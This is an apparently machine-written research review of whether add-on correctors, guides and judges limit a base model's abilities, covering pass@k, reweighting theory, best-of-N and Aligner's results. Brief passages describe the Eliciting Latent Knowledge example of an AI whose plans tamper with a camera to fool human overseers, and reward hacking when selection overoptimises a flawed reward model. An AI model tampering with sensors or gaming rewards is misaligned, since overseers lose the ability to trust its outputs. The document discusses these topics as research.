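# Whether add-on alignment models limit a base model's abilities, and how inference-time methods try to draw those abilities out

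## Base models, add-on alignment models and three ways one could limit the other

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. Because the draws are random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

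Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, so that it gives a high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models for reasoning, calls a model with only this training a base model. It continues documents well, but it may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in ordinary text. In post-training, developers train the base model to respond to instructions instead, using pairs of instructions and good responses, then usually people's preferences between responses. This produces an instruction-tuned model, also called a chat or instruct model. Inference time is when someone uses the finished model.

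The distinction between base models and alignment models is not sharp. Some developers end pretraining with "mid-training" on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) states that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. A base model may therefore have been trained on many chat-style worked solutions before post-training.

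### Why people attach a second model

Alignment means getting a model to behave as people want. The word usually suggests safety and manners, but *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also includes performing tasks accurately, which is why mathematics appears in papers on alignment. The usual method is to retrain the model. An add-on is a separate, often smaller model that corrects or guides the output of an existing model, called the upstream model, without changing its weights.

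Pan and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding retraining. The first is access. The owners of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini keep the weights closed, so outsiders can edit the models' output but cannot retrain them. The second is cost. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite other models' answers, and training it takes the same resources however large the upstream model is. For an upstream model with 70 billion parameters (weights), they put the resources needed for direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on preferred answers, at 11.25 times those needed to train their 7-billion-parameter add-on. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the figure was 22.5 times.

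The remaining reason is that retraining can damage abilities the model already had. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which RLHF lowered scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also cites an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. The survey's definition of the tax includes the word "inevitably", which goes too far. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, the effect varies with the training and the test, and the evidence supports measuring the loss each time rather than assuming it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning so that it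 is zero if the trained model reasons as well as before.

An add-on avoids this risk because it doesn't change the upstream model's weights. But users get the combined output of the two models, which can still be worse than what the upstream model produces alone.

Add-ons act in four ways:

- A corrector can rewrite the finished answer, as Aligner does.
- A corrector can also revise each sentence as it appears and hand the revised text back for the upstream model to continue, the method of Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*.
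- A guide influences which token comes next while the upstream model is writing.
- A judge or adviser scores or comments on the upstream model's work and leaves the writing to the upstream model.

Many studies use "base model" to mean the model before their own method is applied, even if it has already had instruction tuning. Lou and colleagues write of stimulating the potential of "the base model", but their upstream models are Alpaca-7B and the chat and instruct versions of Llama, which are all instruction-tuned. So are all eleven upstream models that Ji and colleagues tested. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on sampling, uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its "base model". Post-training has already brought out some of what such models can do, so experiments on them are weak evidence about how much an add-on could draw from a model that has only been pretrained.

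### Three claims about limits

Lou and colleagues argue that earlier add-ons are "not able to fully elicit the latent knowledge of the upstream model", and that performance on tasks that need ability therefore depends heavily on the add-on's own ability. The worry is reasonable, but "the add-on limits the model" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own experiment. Let U be the score of the upstream model alone, A the score of the add-on alone, and P the score of the pair.

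1. The pair does worse than the upstream model alone (P < U).
2. The pair's gain over the upstream model (P − U) depends on the add-on's size or ability.
3. The pair cannot do better than the add-on could alone (P ≤ A).

Testing Claim 1 requires only a comparison with the unmodified upstream model, and the claim can be true on one test and false on another. The 7-billion-parameter Aligner raised the judged helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat by 5.2% on one set of safety-related questions and lowered it by 6.6% on another. For guides, *To Intervene or Not* (2026) describes methods that must accept or reject each piece of guidance whole. When the guidance is unreliable, accepting it degrades the answer, and rejecting it discards the useful part.

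To test claim 2, researchers have to hold the upstream model fixed and vary the add-on. This claim is the mildest of the three, because an upstream model and its add-on can work extremely well together and still improve with a better add-on.

Claim 3 is the most severe and the hardest to test. Testing it requires a score for the add-on working alone, but a corrector has no natural standalone score because it was trained to revise answers rather than produce them. A fair substitute is the score of a model of the same size and origin that was trained to answer directly.

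Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the upstream model solves 60% of a set of problems, the add-on alone 30% and the pair 65%. Claims 1 and 3 are then false, while claim 2 may be true if a larger add-on would bring the pair to 70%. Now suppose the upstream model still solves 60%, but the add-on alone solves 80% and the pair 75%. Claim 1 is still false, but the result is consistent with claim 3, and it is reasonable to suspect that the pair's score comes mostly from the add-on's own ability. If the add-on is weaker than the upstream model, any gain over the upstream model refutes claim 3 for that task, because the pair must then also outperform the add-on.

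The upstream model can also be the bottleneck. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) notes that methods which sample answers from a frozen model depend on that model's ability to produce good candidates. If none of the sampled proofs is correct, a judge cannot pick a correct one. The relevant property is coverage, meaning how much probability the upstream model gives to good answers.

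### Latent capability and pass@k

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting and sampling. This definition is hard to test because a latent ability and a missing one can look the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and propose examining what it takes to change the behaviour. A latent ability may surface after very little data and computation, whereas teaching a new one means adding information that the model lacked.

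To compute their measure, they show the model training examples one at a time and record its surprisal on the right answer, in bits, before it learns from each. They then subtract the fully trained model's average surprisal on new examples from each value and add up the differences. If surprisal is three bits above that final level on each of the first ten examples and equal to it on the rest, training has absorbed about 30 bits. Counting examples would be a poor substitute, since in one of their toy models a single example removes many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule. They also distinguish learning the expected answer format from acquiring an ability. A base model that solves an equation but never states the result where the grader looks for it scores zero, and a few examples may fix that.

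A testable definition is that a model has a latent capability for a class of problems if it fails them under ordinary conditions but solves them, at a stated rate, after an intervention too small to have supplied the solutions. The last condition is hard to establish for add-ons, because the second model may be able to solve the problems itself. A higher average score is not enough evidence, because two models that are good at different problems can together outscore each one alone without revealing any latent capability. Better evidence comes from individual problems that the add-on cannot solve alone and that the upstream model solves with help but rarely or never without it.

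"Rarely" needs a number, and the usual one is pass@k. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

averaged over all problems in the test. With k = 1 this is just p, the ordinary score for a single attempt.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the standard way to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They credit the metric to earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The paper shows three programming problems on which the model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Ten attempts would solve the second with a probability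 of about 84%, but the third with only 5%. A hundred attempts would raise the third to 39%, and a thousand to more than 99%. In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k samples picked from the n include at least one correct answer: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Using the observed success rate as p in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

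Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so a user may not get the right answer, even when the score is high, unless they can recognise the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when unit tests picked the best of a hundred. It solved only 44.5% when the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Most of the improvement from one sample to a hundred therefore reflected ability that the model had but could not deliver without outside help.

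Pass@1 and pass@k can also rank models differently. Dragoi and colleagues compare a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With five attempts, the first scores 97% and the second still scores 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore warns that training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k.

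Pass@k stops being informative at very large k, since any p above zero eventually brings it to 1. On one probability task whose test set had only 30 possible answers, Dragoi and colleagues' upstream model reached a perfect score with 8,192 samples. Blind guessing among 30 answers would score about 97% with 100 samples. Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts, say 20%. Any claim about latent capability should include a threshold of this kind.

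Even at a moderate k, the choice between a base model and an instruction-tuned one can change the result. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares them at pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of twenty attempts is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base version of LLaMA3-70B scored 95.4% and the instruction-tuned version 91.5%. On the harder Math-500, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 29.0%, against 67.2% after instruction tuning. These scores cannot show whether the small base model was unable to do the mathematics or just did not tend to write out full solutions.

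### "Latent knowledge" and the hope behind weak supervision

Papers on add-ons often use "latent knowledge" to mean latent capability. The phrase comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center report on how to get a model to state truthfully what it knows, which is a different problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted picture looks best. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the picture shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture, the system must in some sense have represented the tampering.

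*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* seeks a way to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the model's own understanding of events. But a reporter that works out what a human would believe after watching a video of the events would do equally well in training. The two reporters give different answers only where humans are fooled, and nobody can supply the correct labels for those cases.

Lou and colleagues cite this report, but their reasoning experiments measure accuracy on mathematics problems with known answers. A model that fails such a problem is not hiding anything from its users in Christiano and colleagues' sense, and raising its score with an add-on does not make it honest. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise uses "latent knowledge" for abilities that training brings out.

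The hope that a weaker model can draw out abilities it lacks from a stronger one goes back to Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned strong base models on labels from much weaker models, mistakes included, and the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. On language-processing tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's score and the score GPT-4 reached with correct labels. Adding a training term that favoured confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

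This method changes the strong model's weights, so its results are encouraging for add-ons but provide little direct evidence about them. The results also vary considerably by setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of AI agents, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter base model. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap on chat preferences, compared with 23% for two researchers who tuned older methods by hand. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that method carried over well to mathematics (94%) but less well to coding (47%). When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production infrastructure, the improvement was within the noise.

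## Theory: what a combination of two models can and cannot do

Some of what a pair of models can do follows from arithmetic alone, and it depends mostly on whether the add-on can write new text. A corrector can produce an answer that the upstream model would never give. A judge can only pick from the upstream model's answers, and a guide that reweights those answers can only make them more or less frequent.

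### Rewriting a finished draft

A corrector receives a question x and a draft y, and writes a final answer z. The upstream model could have written many different drafts, so the probability of a given final answer is a sum over all of them. In nearly the notation of Ji and colleagues, it is

Pr(z | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · μ(z | y, x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the upstream model writes draft y, and μ(z | y, x) is the probability that the corrector turns that draft into z.

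At one extreme, the corrector always copies the draft, so μ is 1 when z equals y and 0 otherwise. The pair then behaves exactly like the upstream model, and the corrector imposes no limit. At the other extreme, the corrector ignores the draft, so μ is the same for every y and comes outside the sum. The draft probabilities add up to 1, which leaves only the corrector's own distribution. The pair is then exactly as good as the corrector, however strong the upstream model is.

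The formula does not cap the pair's performance between these extremes. A corrector that kept every right draft and replaced every wrong one with its own attempt would solve every problem that either model can solve alone. It would have to tell right drafts from wrong ones, which may be easier than solving the problem. It can also use the correct parts of a wrong draft. A small model that could never write a page of algebra may still notice a dropped minus sign, so claim 3, that the pair cannot beat the add-on alone, is not mathematically necessary.

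To get from probabilities to test scores, let a be the upstream model's accuracy, c the share of its right answers that the corrector breaks, and r the share of its wrong answers that the corrector fixes. Accuracy after correction is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r.

A corrector that fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones would raise an upstream model's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.575, leave an accuracy of 0.80 unchanged, and lower one of 0.90 to 0.875. The corrector's fix and break rates are the same in all three cases, but a stronger upstream model gives it fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break.

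Correction helps when (1 − a)r is greater than ac, so the break-even point is

a/(1 − a) = r/c.

The left side rises steeply as accuracy increases, from 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 to 19 at 0.95 (Reitich, 2026, *Correction and Corruption*). At 0.95, a corrector that turns more than one in nineteen right answers wrong does net harm, even if it fixes every wrong answer.

The fix rate may also fall as models improve, because the remaining errors are the hard ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a 2026 study of models that revise their own answers, the most accurate model (94%) fixed only 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. At 94% accuracy and that fix rate, revision raises accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about 1.1% of right answers. A separate corrector might find different mistakes, but two models often fail on the same problems. Iyengar (2026), in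 *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved individual problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. An add-on's average score is therefore a poor guide to how many of the upstream model's errors it can fix.

One remedy is to revise fewer answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) analyses a gate that triggers revision only when confidence in the draft is low. If such a gate sends the same corrector 80% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones, and the corrector's rates on those drafts stay the same, then over all drafts r drops to 0.16 and c to 0.01. The break-even accuracy rises from 0.80 to about 0.94. The upstream model with accuracy 0.50 still reaches 0.575, and the one with accuracy 0.90 now improves to 0.907. Adding a modest ability to recognise errors can therefore help more than making the corrector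 better at fixing them.

Reitich measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems with two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model solved the problems alone and then again after seeing the other's worked solutions. The other model is an adviser here, but the same accounting applies to any before-and-after comparison. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and broke 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Because Llama started with more than five times as many right answers as wrong ones, its fix rate had to be more than five times its breakage rate for accuracy to improve.

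With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of 173 right ones, going from 34.6% to 85.2%. It solved 253 more problems than it had alone, but only seven more than Llama had alone. It is reasonable to suspect that most of the gain was Llama's ability passing through Mistral, as claim 3 predicts.

### Correcting more than once

The accuracy formula can also be written as r + (1 − c − r)a. The factor 1 − c − r is the share of any difference in upstream accuracy that remains after correction. For the corrector above, it is 0.75, so if one upstream model is ten points more accurate than another, its pair is 7.5 points more accurate.

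Each further round multiplies the difference by 0.75. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if r and c stay constant, accuracy converges to r/(r + c), regardless of where it started.

| Upstream accuracy | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.729 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
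| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.824 | 0.80 |

Enough rounds of correction therefore erase the upstream model's advantage. The corrector's two rates determine the final score, even though the corrector uses the draft in every round.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on eight models that revised their own answers for five rounds, and it fitted the results well. They also changed the starting accuracy and found that it barely affected the final accuracy. When they supplied a perfect checker, so that no right answer was changed to a wrong one, accuracy climbed towards 100%. This can happen only if every problem has some chance of being fixed. More rounds do nothing for a problem that the corrector can never fix, and the average fix rate must fall as the easier errors disappear.

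### Correcting a chain of steps

Mathematical solutions usually take several steps that depend on one another. If a solution needs ten steps and each is right with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A corrector that checks each step as it appears, fixing half of the wrong steps and breaking 1% of the right ones, raises step accuracy to 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9655 and the chance of a fully right solution to about 0.70. If the corrector breaks 3% of the right steps instead, step accuracy is 0.9465 and the chance of a fully right solution is about 0.58, slightly lower than with no corrector.

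The break-even rule explains why two percentage points matter so much. At a step accuracy of 0.95, the fix rate has to be 19 times the breakage rate. A corrector that sees only whole answers, 60% of which are right, needs a ratio of only 1.5. Correcting step by step gives the add-on more chances to help, and each mistake may be easier to fix, but the add-on can also spoil a good solution at any of its ten steps.

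These illustrative figures assume that each step has the same chance of being right whatever happened before, that the corrector's rates never change, and that one surviving error ruins the answer. The first assumption does not hold for real models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. When they planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

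The chance of a perfect solution depends only on how often the model errs when everything so far is right. The product therefore still holds under this kind of dependence, if 0.95 is the chance that a step is right when all earlier steps are right. The dependence is a reason to correct early, though, because a corrector applied only to the finished answer will often face several related mistakes.

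Differences between steps and between problems are harder to ignore. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start, even when the history contained no errors. If step accuracy is 1 on half the problems and 0.90 on the other half, the average is still 0.95, but models solve 67% of ten-step problems instead of the 60% they would solve if it were 0.95 on every problem.

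### Reweighting the upstream model's answers

Guides and judges change which of the upstream model's answers come out. The standard theory starts with a reward R(x, y), a number for how good answer y is. Simply maximising the reward would always produce the top-scoring answer, including one that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring. So the usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The best distribution under this objective is

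π*(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets the reward count for more.

To prove this, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective, for any candidate distribution q, as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from π*. The first term does not depend on q and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q = π*. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, the formula for π* raises each base probability to a power, which gives the power distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory, and says that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

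Suppose 10% of a base model's answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, reweighting multiplies the odds of a right answer by e², about 7.4, which raises its probability to 45%. With β = 0.25, the probability rises to 86%. But reweighting only multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

In practice the limit is less absolute, because the formula that converts logits to probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability. Even an answer with a probability of one in a trillion is technically within reach. Bringing it to even odds takes a reward advantage of about 28β over the alternatives, and an equally large scoring error on any common wrong answer would promote that answer instead. For a very rare solution, the reward has to supply nearly all of the information about what to write,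 so it is hard to call the ability latent in the base model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly uses the same objective. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that sampling from π* at inference time is the counterpart of training a model to imitate π*. An ideal add-on could therefore match the ideal result of that training without changing the base model's weights.

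Reweighting is difficult to do one token at a time. A guide can add a score to a token's logit, which multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of the score, up to normalisation. The correct multiplier is the value of the text so far, which is the average of exp(R/β) over all the ways the base model might finish it. Estimating this value is harder than judging whether a partial solution looks good, because it depends on the base model. Half a proof has a higher value if a strong model will finish it, so a perfect guide for one base model may be a poor guide for another.

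If the guide has access to these values, it can reach answers that repeated sampling would practically never find. Rohatgi and colleagues compare this approach with a method that samples complete answers and rejects most of them. Suppose the target distribution at most doubles the probability of any token. Over 20 tokens, its probability for the whole answer can be 2^20 times the base model's, so the rejection method may need about a million samples, while the guide needs only a couple of tries per token.

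Small errors in the values accumulate, though. In an example from the same paper, the base model picks the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and the target is random text without *c*. The guide correctly rules out *c* but overvalues every text that ends in *a* by 10%, so it writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is too small to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters it produces about 238 too many *a*'s, nearly five times the normal random variation. The text still never contains *c*, so the error distorts the mix of answers without making any of them wrong. In a second, more damaging example, the guide's values are accurate but arrive one token late. They no longer distinguish between the candidates for the next token, so the guide has no effect.

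Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy lets the program erase tokens as well as add them. It moves randomly forwards and backwards through the tree of possible answers, with odds set by the base model and the guide, so it can still undo a bad choice when the guide's warning comes late. They prove that for a broad class of errors this prevents the loss from growing with the length of the answer. The guarantee requires extra computation and still relies on the guide's values being roughly right.

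### Picking one of many attempts

Best-of-N, the simplest kind of selection, draws N answers from the upstream model and returns the one that a judge scores highest. With a perfect judge, the pair's accuracy is the upstream model's pass@k with k = N. Drawing 64 answers then raises a 5% chance of solving a problem to 96%, but raises a 0.1% chance to only 6%.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the general fact that best-of-N can raise the probability of any answer at most N-fold, however the judge chooses among the answers. This limit explains the second figure, since 64 times 0.1% is 6.4%. A 95% chance of getting at least one right answer requires about 60 tries in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

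Average accuracy is misleading in this calculation. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them given ten tries at each. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Real judges also make mistakes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, followed by a random pick from those it accepts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. As N grows, accuracy approaches

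tp / (tp + f(1 − p)),

which is the share of accepted answers that are right. Consider a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On the problem with p = 0.05, the ceiling is 49%, about half of what a perfect judge achieves with 64 tries. With p = 0.001 it is 1.8%, however many answers one draws. When right answers are rare, even a careful judge mostly accepts wrong ones.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

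Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method could do with samples from a base model and an imperfect reward model. They describe coverage with a coefficient C, which compares the base model with a better distribution that one would like to match. For each answer drawn from the better distribution, they take the ratio of its probability there to its probability under the base model, and C is the average of these ratios. A high C means poor coverage. If the better distribution consists of the base model's right answers in their original proportions, C is 1/p, which is 20 for the problem with p = 0.05 and 1,000 for the one with p = 0.001.

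Their lower bound holds for every method of this type, however many samples it draws. For C of at least 16, there are always cases in which the method falls short of the better distribution's reward by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. With an error of 0.001, the guaranteed shortfall in such cases is about 0.035 for C = 20 and 0.25 for C = 1,000. The reason is easy to see on the harder problem. A reward model that scores every right answer as wrong has a mean squared error of only 0.001, because right answers are that rare. It looks excellent on average and is useless for finding a solution. This is a worst case, and a particular reward model may do much better. But a low average error is no evidence that it will.

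For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall that has two terms. The first shrinks roughly as C/N, because drawing more samples makes it more likely that one is a good answer. The second grows as √(N · ε²), because more samples also make it more likely that a fault in the reward model gives a bad answer a high score. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as N increases, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

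The same paper's experiments show both outcomes. With N = 8,192 on GSM8K, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while a 7-billion-parameter one raised it by 13.1%. This fits claim 2, that the gain depends on the add-on, but the larger reward model did not always produce the larger gain. On MATH, a 3-billion-parameter reward model produced a gain of 41.7%, compared with 21.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The reward models also came from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

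Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that limits how far a high score can raise the probability of a rare answer. Its accuracy doesn't collapse as N grows. With the weakest reward model, it gave a 0.9% gain on GSM8K instead of the 5.6% loss, though the gain is too small to distinguish from noise. Sriraman and Block disagree that best-of-N is inferior in general. They judge answers by how often they win a comparison with another answer, and prove that by this measure best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They agree that too large an N can lead to reward hacking, and suggest picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples instead.

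The dispute matters little for mathematics. When answers are either right or wrong, Huang and colleagues' theory also predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. Tuning N is the hard part, because the best value depends on p and on the judge's errors, and both vary from problem to problem.

These results all assume that the judge is given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a judge can be learned from examples. The training data are prompts, several answers to each from the base model, and labels for which answers are good. The paper assumes that, for practically every prompt, the base model gives a good answer with at least some fixed probability. The method learns to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

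Whether this can work depends on how varied the possible grading rules are. Suppose a list contains prompts with two answers each, and however we mark one answer to each prompt as good and the other as bad, some possible grading rule agrees with all the marks. Then labels for part of the list give no information about the rest. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when such lists have a maximum length.

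The condition concerns the grading rules, not the ability to write good answers, which supports the hope that a weak model can select well from a strong one's work. However, the result shows only what is possible. It assumes that the true grading rule is among those the learner considers, and it does not establish how many labelled examples a judge of mathematical proofs would need.

### What experiments have to measure

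These formulas don't give the values of r, c and p for real models, and test reports usually leave them out. In a published experiment that Reitich discusses, GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or it could have fixed all nine and changed seventeen right answers to wrong ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record whether each answer was right before and after correction.

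The rates also depend on the whole set-up, so they can change even when the models stay the same. In a programming test, Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already worked, and it broke 28 of them. With the same instructions and starting programs, it broke 100 when it also received a helper file written by another model. A breakage rate measured on one kind of task, or with one kind of prompt, may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

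Coverage is hard to measure when success rates are low, which is where it matters most for latent capability. If a base model fails a problem 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, since a model with that rate would fail all 64 attempts about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures. Researchers who draw only a handful of samples and then credit an add-on with solving "impossible" problems cannot tell whether the base model lacked the ability or was unlucky.

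## Experiments in which a small model rewrites the finished answer

Ji and colleagues built Aligner, the best-known model for correcting finished answers, to make other models' answers more helpful, harmless and honest. Their results are good evidence about tone and safety but weak evidence about ability. Later experiments give better evidence about ability in mathematics and code, because they count how many wrong answers a second model fixes and how many right answers it makes wrong.

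### How Aligner learns to correct

Ji and colleagues gathered about 27,000 questions from public collections of user requests and safety tests. Open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters answered them, and the researchers turned the results into 50,000 training examples, each with a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The researchers kept original answers that already met their principles, which may account for the rest.

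GPT-4's instructions were to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, without adding outside information or writing a new answer. Examples like these train a model to edit for safety and politeness, but not to find errors in calculations.

Training is ordinary fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. If x is the question, y_o the original answer and y_c the corrected one, training minimises the average of

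−log μ(y_c | y_o, x),

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer. The upstream model does not appear in this loss, so one trained corrector can be attached to any model that produces text.

To justify the loss, Ji and colleagues start from the pair's probability of producing y_c, which is a sum over all possible drafts and so at least as large as the term for the one draft y_o. Taking negative logarithms gives

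−log Pr(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π(y_o | x).

The last term depends only on the upstream model, so lowering the corrector's loss lowers an upper limit on the pair's loss. The limit is loose because any particular draft is very improbable, and it does not guarantee good corrections of drafts from a much stronger model.

Before this training, the researchers warm up the corrector by teaching it to copy. They take part of the data, replace each correction with the original answer, and train the corrector on these pairs. In the main training, it then learns to change answers where the real corrections differ from the originals. The researchers tried warm-up sets of 2% to 50% of the data and found that the warm-up improved the final result. It should also reduce the risk of making good answers worse.

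Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters once each, then attached them to 11 upstream models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama2-70B-Chat.

### What Aligner's scores measure

In most of the tests, GPT-4 and human annotators compared the original answer with the corrected one. The score is the number of wins for the corrected answer minus the number of losses, divided by the total number of comparisons, including ties. A score of 10% can mean 55 wins and 45 losses in a hundred comparisons, or 10 wins and 90 ties.

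| Score | 2B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, average of 11 models | 66.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| "Reasoning", average of 11 models | 36.4% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| "Reasoning", GPT-4 only | 2.3% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| Helpfulness on BeaverTails, average | 17.0% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| Helpfulness on HarmfulQA, average | 18.8% | 16.1% | 17.9% |
| Truthfulness, GPT-4 only | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |

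The paper's abstract reports an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% for the 7B corrector. This matches the mean of the empathy and "reasoning" averages, 82.5% and 55.2%. The two columns the paper labels "helpful" average 21.9%, and they come from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, both sets of safety-related questions. The body of the paper uses this lower figure, and the 17.5% gain it reports for GPT-4 also comes from those two columns.

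The "reasoning" score comes from DialogSum, a collection of dialogues with written summaries. Summarising a conversation takes comprehension, but doing it well is weak evidence that a model can carry out a long calculation. None of the five main test sets contains mathematics.

With that caveat, the summaries support claim 2, that the gain depends on the add-on. The average gain rises with each step in size, and on GPT-4 it rises fourfold. The step from 2B to 7B does not isolate the effect of size, because the smallest corrector started from Google's Gemma and the other two from Llama 2. Helpfulness does not rise steadily with size. Another comparison in the paper suggests that a small corrector leaves some of a strong model's ability unused. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for the 7B Aligner. Aligner improved harmlessness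 more, by 26.9% against 15.3%.

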